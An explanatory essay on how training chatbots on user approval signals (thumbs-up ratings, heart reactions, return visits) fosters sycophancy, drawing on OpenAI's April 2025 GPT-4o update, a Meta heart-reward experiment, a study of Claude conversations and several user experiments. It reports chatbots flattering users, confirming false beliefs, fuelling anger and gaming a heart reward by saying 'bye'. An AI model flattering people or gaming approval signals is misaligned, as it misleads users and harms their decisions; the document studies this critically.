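A user can give a thumbs-up to a response they would not endorse later. For example, someone told that leaving a steady job is a brilliant plan might press thumbs-up, then run out of savings months later.

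### How a rating becomes a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. The model first learns from examples of good answers. It then writes new answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

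As in a feed, the result depends a lot on how the signals are weighted. Suppose a user plans to leave their job, and a chatbot could either call the plan brilliant or ask how they will pay the rent. In this invented example, the frank answer scores 0.30 higher on the developer's main signal. The flattering answer scores 0.20 higher on a new signal based on thumbs-up ratings, and another change to the training favours it by 0.15. Either addition alone would leave the frank answer ahead, by 0.10 or 0.15, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05.

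### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI believes something like this happened to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later and then began restoring an earlier version.

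The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company called this an early assessment. It did not say how the rewards were weighted or report a test that removed only the thumbs reward, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

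OpenAI was blunter about the ratings in its first statement, quoted on the company's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Before the release, some expert testers inside OpenAI said the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' concerns and released the model. It has since said it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests look good.

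### Return visits

Other figures besides ratings also favoured the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for *The New York Times*. They report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure.

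Engineers narrowed many versions of the update down to a handful and tested them on some users. According to four employees, one version, called HH internally, stood out because people preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised people extravagantly, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI confirms that it looks at "usage patterns" as well as ratings in such tests, but does not mention return rates.

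In this case, the same version did better on both ratings and return visits. Return visits might have corrected the ratings, since a person who gets bad advice has a reason to stay away. But advice to leave a job or confront a relative can take months to go wrong, and a test that ends before the update ships will miss most of the consequences.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to returning users because a return "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That argument is reasonable for errands, and Bing's experimenters chose sessions per user as a metric on similar grounds, but it is weaker for personal advice. A person may consult a chatbot about their marriage every night because it helps or because it always takes their side, and a log of visits doesn't distinguish the two.

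OpenAI used return visits to choose between finished versions of the model, and nothing in the reporting suggests that it also trained the model directly on them. Choosing between versions shapes a model's behaviour less than training does, because there are only a few versions to choose from. But a company that chose the most habit-forming version at every update could still end up with a very clingy chatbot.

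After the release, many of ChatGPT's most vocal users hated the version that testers had liked. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. Testers may have enjoyed compliments in private that lost their value once users compared notes and found that ChatGPT was praising everyone in the same way.

Return visits remained important to OpenAI. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated people less, and some users complained that the new model was colder. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

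### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

A Meta experiment shows more precisely what a chatbot learns from users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people can add to answers from Meta AI, the company's chatbot. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a user would add a heart to a given answer, using a million answers, a tenth of which had received hearts.

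They then trained three versions of a chatbot, each with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both based on trained annotators' judgments. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta tried each version on about a million messages from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 10,000 answers | 10 | 11 | 12.8 |
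| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger weight increased hearts by 28%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller weight increased them by 9.7%, with a margin of error from just above zero to about 19%. The answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

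People often add a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. Training on hearts therefore taught the chatbot to say goodbye even when nobody was leaving. The version with the largest weight sometimes said it turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

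This is almost the reverse of what happened to BlenderBot, which became more provocative when researchers tuned it to get another reply. A chatbot may learn to prolong conversations if it is rewarded for replies and to end them if it is rewarded for hearts, but neither reward measures whether the person got what they came for.

The model predicted hearts very well across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average predicted score and the rate of hearts in live tests. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since few people like being refused. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data, with little success, and relied on the safety reward to compensate.

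They describe the 28% gain as compatible with maintaining helpfulness and safety. That is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score and a drop in the safety score. The description is fairer for the version with the smaller weight, which they prefer.

The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with return visits. When the share of a new user's first-day answers that received a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still using Meta AI in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are only correlations, since people who take to chatbots easily may give more hearts and also be more likely to return. Choosing hearts on this basis also assumes that returning is good for users, an assumption that proved wrong for OpenAI.

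### What users approved of in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that might leave people worse off and checked how users had rated them. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

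A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the team mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for three kinds:

- Reality distortion: Claude confirms a doubtful belief, such as a user's theory that colleagues are spying on them.
- Value judgment distortion: the user lets Claude decide what is right, for instance by asking whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions, for instance by sending a partner messages that Claude wrote word for word.

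One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind. Over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. That is a loose test, since "mild" is within one level of every grade except "severe".

The team applied this method to 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025. The most common severe potential was for reality distortion, which appeared in 0.076% of them. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

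The team also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds and across different subjects, so users did not seem to find them unpleasant. They may still have preferred a more careful answer, but nobody knows how they would have rated one.

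Some conversations contained signs of harm that had already happened. In about 50 of them, people reported sending messages that Claude had drafted to partners, relatives or exes, and many regretted it immediately. One summary quotes phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In about 50 others, people had come to believe elaborate falsehoods, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of them still believed the falsehoods Claude had confirmed.

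Users who had adopted false beliefs again gave an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings, while the share was well below average among users who had acted against their own values.

The second result follows partly from the method. Sharma and colleagues often identified such actions by the user's expressions of regret, and a person who tells a chatbot "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The study also compares different people rather than following one person from an early rating to a later one. It does suggest that a thumbs button can register harm if the user discovers the harm and returns to the same conversation to report it, which people who still hold their false beliefs have no reason to do.

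Anthropic does not have to reward whatever users like. The team also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They gave it 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers and had it pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. The answers it picked were disempowering about as often as the answers in general. The model did not favour such answers, as users apparently did, but it did little to discourage them.

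### Do people want a sycophantic chatbot?

Experiments can show how people react to different answers to similar questions. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 1,604 people either read a chatbot's verdict on a quarrel or discuss a quarrel of their own with a chatbot. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), 500 people tried three chatbots and chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to.

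Flattery did less well in two other experiments. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had about 1,500 people make decisions such as investing money or estimating a tax bill, in some cases with a chatbot's help. For *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each talk to one of four chatbots about policies such as a four-day working week.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | Result |
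|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A chatbot that called the user's actions justified, and one that called them unjustified | Sycophantic answers scored 9% higher for quality and 13% higher for willingness to use the chatbot again |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots | 54.6% chose the affirming one, against 33% by chance |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary chatbot and a more sycophantic one | The more sycophantic one scored lower for usefulness and enjoyment, and slightly fewer people wanted it again |
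| Naveed and Fain | An "objective" chatbot, an ordinary one and two sycophantic ones | The objective one scored lowest for respect and satisfaction; the other three did not differ reliably |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each team used for comparison. Cheng and colleagues told their second chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Their 9% is the difference between an answer that excuses people and one that condemns them, which is surprisingly small for such a strong contrast. Ibrahim and colleagues used a milder alternative, a neutral chatbot with a second step that removed validating language from its answers, so it too was less affirming than the chatbots most people use.

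The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study already tended to side with the user. About 62% of its arguments supported the choice the person was leaning towards, compared with 77% for a more sycophantic version. They suggest that today's chatbots may already offer about as much validation as people want. Naveed and Fain's results fit that idea, since people rated the ordinary chatbot above the objective one but did not rate the more flattering one higher still.

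HH seems to be an exception, because testers preferred it even though it was more sycophantic than an ordinary chatbot. But OpenAI's engineers were also trying to improve the new versions at science and coding, so the testers may have liked HH for other reasons and put up with the compliments.

The subject of the conversation also matters. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants earned a bonus only if they estimated a tax bill correctly, and being told that they were on the right track did not help them do that. People who bring a quarrel to a chatbot may want comfort more than an answer. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who chose the affirming chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Dana might want strict accuracy when she asks about her night-shift pay, but loyalty when she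 asks whether she was right to snub a colleague.

A chatbot that takes its users' side can give them bad advice. In live conversations studied by Cheng and colleagues, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were more convinced that they had been in the right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Thumbs-up ratings leave out people like the colleague Dana snubbed, who are affected by the advice but can't rate it.

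### Whether rating data favours flattery in general

If people generally preferred agreement, that preference should show up in the data chatbots learn from. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between answers. They distinguished warranted from unwarranted agreement, since confirming a user's claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia, for example, is not flattery.

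In Chatbot Arena, where website visitors choose between two chatbots' answers, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8% of the time. In the other half of cases, the two were equally agreeable. The gap was 8.6 points, compared with 10.6 in a collection of choices that paid workers made for Anthropic and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which drew on people in five countries and aimed to capture a range of values. The gap was often largest where the user was right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback does not broadly teach chatbots to flatter.

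Their conclusion is sound for the average conversation but too reassuring for some kinds of conversation. When Chatbot Arena users made moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' software judged invalid, the gap was 23.4 points, compared with 14.2 for valid factual claims. For the same kind of invalid claim, the gap was only 3.4 points among the paid workers, and people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

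Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users judging answers to their own questions, so they are the group of the three most like people who press thumbs-up in ChatGPT. Personal quarrels are also where both Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues found that people liked being affirmed. A developer could therefore reduce the problem by relying less on users' ratings in those conversations, while still using their ratings of answers about recipes and computer code.

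### When a thumbs-down punishes the truth

A thumbs-down can mislead in the other direction, by marking a good answer as bad. Suppose Dana asks whether the hospital owes her back pay for last winter. The chatbot checks the rules she pasted in and correctly tells her it doesn't. She has been counting on the money, so she presses thumbs-down.

OpenAI says that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", and that may well be true overall. In another invented example, a chatbot gives 1,000 answers about pay, of which 100 contain a mistake, 100 are correct but unwelcome, and 800 are correct and welcome. If users press thumbs-down on 40% of the mistaken answers, 20% of the unwelcome ones and 1% of the rest, they press it 40 + 20 + 8 = 68 times, and 40 of those presses, or 59%, mark mistakes.

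The signal could still train a chatbot to answer Dana's question wrongly. When the truth is unwelcome, the honest answer gets a thumbs-down 20% of the time. A false answer that promises her the money might get one only 5% of the time, because she won't discover the error until payday. A system trained on these ratings would score better if it told people like Dana that they were owed money.

Naveed and Fain provide the best evidence that people mark down frank answers, though it is indirect. They asked each of their chatbots questions from a test of common misconceptions and had a simulated user argue for a wrong answer. The objective chatbot ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. But in the policy discussions, people rated the objective chatbot lower than the ordinary one, with averages of 3.76 versus 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction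 and 3.73 versus 4.26 for trust.

So people trusted the more reliable chatbot less. But they were not rating its accuracy on the test, and questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics have no agreed truth for them to resent. The objective chatbot may also have had a worse manner. It was instructed to be respectful, but people rated it only 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic chatbot. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they did not vary tone and agreement separately. If tone explains most of the difference, developers could easily remedy it by teaching chatbots to break bad news kindly.

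Researchers could settle the matter better with a separate test. They could write warm and cool versions of a correct answer and of a false but pleasing one, then see which of the four people rate lower.

### What carries over from feeds

Rage bait mostly doesn't carry over from social media feeds to chatbots. It thrives in feeds because a furious reply counts in its favour, whereas a user who is furious with a chatbot can press thumbs-down, which counts against the answer. If a company rewards further messages or return visits instead, a chatbot that annoys people into correcting it can look successful.

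Chatbot ratings, like clicks on social media, can reward anger at other people. When Milli and colleagues ranked timelines by what Twitter users said they wanted, the timelines still included attacks on the users' opponents. A person who is angry with a neighbour may similarly give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that shares their anger. OpenAI lists fuelling anger among the effects of its April update. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or encouraged plans for a confrontation. Because the user approves of these answers, a test for disapproval won't detect the problem.

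This limits what chatbot developers can borrow from feeds. If a feed misinterprets Dana's reply, its developers can improve it by asking her whether she wants more posts like the one she answered. Chatbot developers already ask users what they like, and the ratings they get are part of the problem. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised more ways for users to test models and give direct feedback before a release. More testers would make the averages more precise, but if they rate each answer right after reading it, they may well like the next HH just as much.

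Better ratings would not remove every source of sycophancy, because some of it arises after training, when a chatbot is given information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a description of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

### Asking again later

A company could ask for a second rating once the user has had time to act. In an invented example, 80% of users give the flattering answer about leaving a job a thumbs-up at once, and 60% give one to the frank answer. Six months later, only 40% still approve of the flattering answer, while 70% approve of the frank one, so the ranking has reversed. No published study has followed chatbot users' ratings of the same advice in this way. The nearest thing to evidence that such reversals happen is the regret that Sharma and colleagues found among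 people who had sent Claude's messages.

Like a survey about a feed, a follow-up would have to reach a random sample of users, including those who have stopped using the chatbot. Even then, a later rating depends on luck as well as the quality of the advice. Someone may leave a job on terrible advice, happen to find a better one and feel grateful. Over thousands of users the luck should average out, if the company randomly assigns them to different versions of the chatbot.

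For some questions, developers can check a chatbot's answer without asking for an opinion. Dana's payslip will show whether the chatbot got her pay right, and developers can test whether a program runs. Such checks can matter even when people's opinions are sincere. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, the more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their decisions than the ordinary one did, so it would have scored better in a survey asking how sure they were. But on tasks with a correct answer, it seems to have reduced their errors by less, though that difference was not always statistically reliable.

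Using a chatbot for longer does not by itself make people better judges of it. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal matters with an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks. Users of the affirming chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, but they ended up slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They had little reason to connect the two, and would probably still have rated the chatbot highly later on.

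Later ratings are therefore likely to help most when users see the consequences of what they did, such as an ex-partner blocking them after they send a message. They will help least with beliefs that nothing can disprove, such as a conspiracy theory in which every coincidence counts as confirmation. Someone who ended a friendship on a chatbot's advice may also never learn what an apology would have done. To find out whether the advice was good, a researcher might have to ask the friend.
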